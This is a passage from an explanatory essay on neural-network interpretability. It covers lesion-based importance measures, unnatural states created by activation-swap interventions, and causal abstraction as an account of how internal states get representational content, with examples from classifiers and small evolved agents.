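where $Y$ is the correct digit, $X$ is the whole layer and $X_{-i}$ is the other four units. This is the share of the layer's information about the digit that disappears without unit $i$. It includes information that the unit holds only in combination with others. If two units reveal the answer only together, as in the XOR example, each has a $v_i$ of 1.

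The researchers then held each unit at zero and measured the drop in accuracy on new images. Removing units with a higher $v_i$ generally reduced accuracy more. The rank correlation between $v_i$ and the drop was 0.72 over all the units, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers separately. Several common ways of estimating a unit's importance, such as the size of its connection strengths, did not consistently predict the drop.

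They also trained networks in which one randomly chosen unit in a layer was silent each time the network processed an image. This reduced the layer's average vulnerability, the sum of its five $v_i$ values, by a factor of about 100 and hardly changed the network's accuracy. Removing a single unit from such a layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. So an experimenter can use a recording to tell, before removing any units, that single lesions are likely to miss redundant ones.

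The four-unit agent shows how $v_i$ can be misleading. A has a $v_i$ of 0 because B and D both determine its value, so removing A loses no information about the food. Yet holding A at zero lowers the agent's fitness by 0.4, because the motors get their direction from A and can't switch to B or D. Gutknecht and colleagues recognize that an ideal decoder could use the remaining copies but a network with fixed connections might not, so their measure gives only a lower bound on the damage.

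The correlation is evidence that information about the digit goes together with damage in these classifiers. Zero falls between two of the eight levels the units normally take, so some of the damage might come from the unusual value. An experimenter would need to shuffle a unit's values between images to find out how much of the damage occurs because the unit no longer matches the digit.

### States the network never enters

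The problem of unusual values also affects swaps. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the natural states of two units all lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One state is (1, 0) and another is (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first state into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each value is natural on its own. They prove that this can happen with almost any shape of natural states. They also found unnatural states when they tested three common intervention methods on language models.

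An unnatural state may be harmless. If later parts of the network respond only to whether a value is positive, it doesn't matter that the value is larger than usual. But it can also activate a pathway that normally plays no part in the behaviour. Grant and colleagues show this with a small circuit that distinguishes two classes, A and B. Three hidden units receive a state made up of four numbers, and the circuit chooses class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. There are two natural states for each class. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to each B state:

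| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the change, the circuit chooses A in both cases. But for the first B state, it does so only because unit 3 switches on, which never happens naturally. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly take that result as evidence about how the circuit normally recognizes A.

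A change can also appear harmless in one situation and alter behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting how far each one moves the network from its natural states.

Their remedy applies when the experimenter trains a method to find which part of the network's state to swap. For each swap, they average natural states that have the combination of features the swap should produce. During training, they penalize the method if the swapped state is far from this average. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty made the swapped states more natural without making the swaps less successful. In a simpler artificial task, a version of the penalty also helped the method work on classes left out of its training.

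Grant and colleagues say that this reduces the risk of activating an abnormal pathway but doesn't remove it. The average can be an unnatural state. In their small circuit, the average of the two natural A states gives a total of 0, so the circuit would not classify it as A. The averages in Hope's stimulation method had the same weakness.

Small evolved agents allow a more direct check. A Markov brain with eight binary nodes has only 256 possible states, so an experimenter can list those that occur during the task and see whether a swap has produced a state that is not on the list.

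### From causal structure to content

A successful swap is evidence that a state represents a particular feature, but it does not explain why the state represents it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the evidence to the explanation through causal abstraction. Causal abstraction defines precisely when a simple algorithm describes what a more complicated system does, including what it would do after an intervention.

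Their example task is to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs are "same" or both are "different". For two circles and two squares, the answer is yes, because both pairs are "same". A simple algorithm for this task has a variable $B_1$ for whether the first pair is the same, a variable $B_2$ for whether the second pair is, and an output that checks whether $B_1$ equals $B_2$.

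In a small hand-built network, two units compare the second pair of objects. If the objects have the values $x_3$ and $x_4$, one unit outputs $\max(0, x_3-x_4)$ and the other $\max(0, x_4-x_3)$. The two outputs are equal only when the objects are the same, so the units correspond to $B_2$ together but not individually.

For the algorithm to be a causal abstraction, this correspondence has to hold under interventions:

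$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, and $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$. The matching intervention on the algorithm is $\omega(i)$, and the function $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation holds if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

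Geiger and colleagues suggest that a network's internal state gets its content from its role in such an algorithm. On this account, the two units represent whether the items in the second pair are the same because they have the causal role of $B_2$. The account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content and does not explain how they get it. For an agent that finds food, the experimenter can at least observe what its sensors respond to and where it moves.

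The account also makes misrepresentation depend on which algorithm we choose. Suppose a trained network treats one pair of different objects as the same. We can say it follows the simple algorithm but misrepresents that pair. We could also write a more complicated algorithm with an exception for the pair, which would fit the network perfectly and leave no error to explain. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons to prefer the simple algorithm, for instance that simpler algorithms may generally predict better, or that a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

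In an evolved agent, fitness gives a further reason to count unit A's mismatches as errors. The agent loses food in exactly the 100 trials where A doesn't match the food's side, and correcting A recovers that food. Describing A as correctly tracking "the food's side, except in these 100 trials" would be more accurate, but it would hide what the agent gains when A matches the food. Training error could provide a similar standard for a trained network if the experimenter can identify the state to correct.

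### Losing the natural unit

Identifying that state is often the hardest part. When researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs, they could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of individual units. They found a match only after rotating the space of the units' values, which replaces each unit with a weighted combination of several. In the maze agent, too, the states that mattered were combinations spread over 128 units.

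An evolved agent's units are a more obvious place to start, although some evolved recurrent networks also spread information over many units. Hope could test all 128 sets of units in his seven-unit circle-catcher. The maze agent has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ sets, not counting weighted combinations, which are unlimited, so an experimenter must search for a promising combination. The more freedom the search has, the weaker the evidence from a successful match. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Sutter and others that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible search could match any algorithm to a network. One safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network and to test the chosen combination on inputs not used in the search.

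The difficulty comes mainly from size, since an experimenter could lesion every combination of units in Gutknecht's five-unit layers. The history of a trained network is harder to examine, whatever its size. Researchers can save copies of the network during training to find when a state first affects behaviour. But gradient descent changes all the connections a little at every step, so there is usually no single mutation to add or remove, and there are no competing lineages to count.

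Researchers could still test whether training favoured a state because of what it tracks. They would continue training from a saved copy of the network twice, once normally and once with the state's values shuffled between examples. If the connections that use the state grew stronger only in the normal run, training had probably rewarded the state's match with the feature. If they grew equally in both runs, the state must have been useful for some other reason, just as unit D is useful for keeping the motors running.
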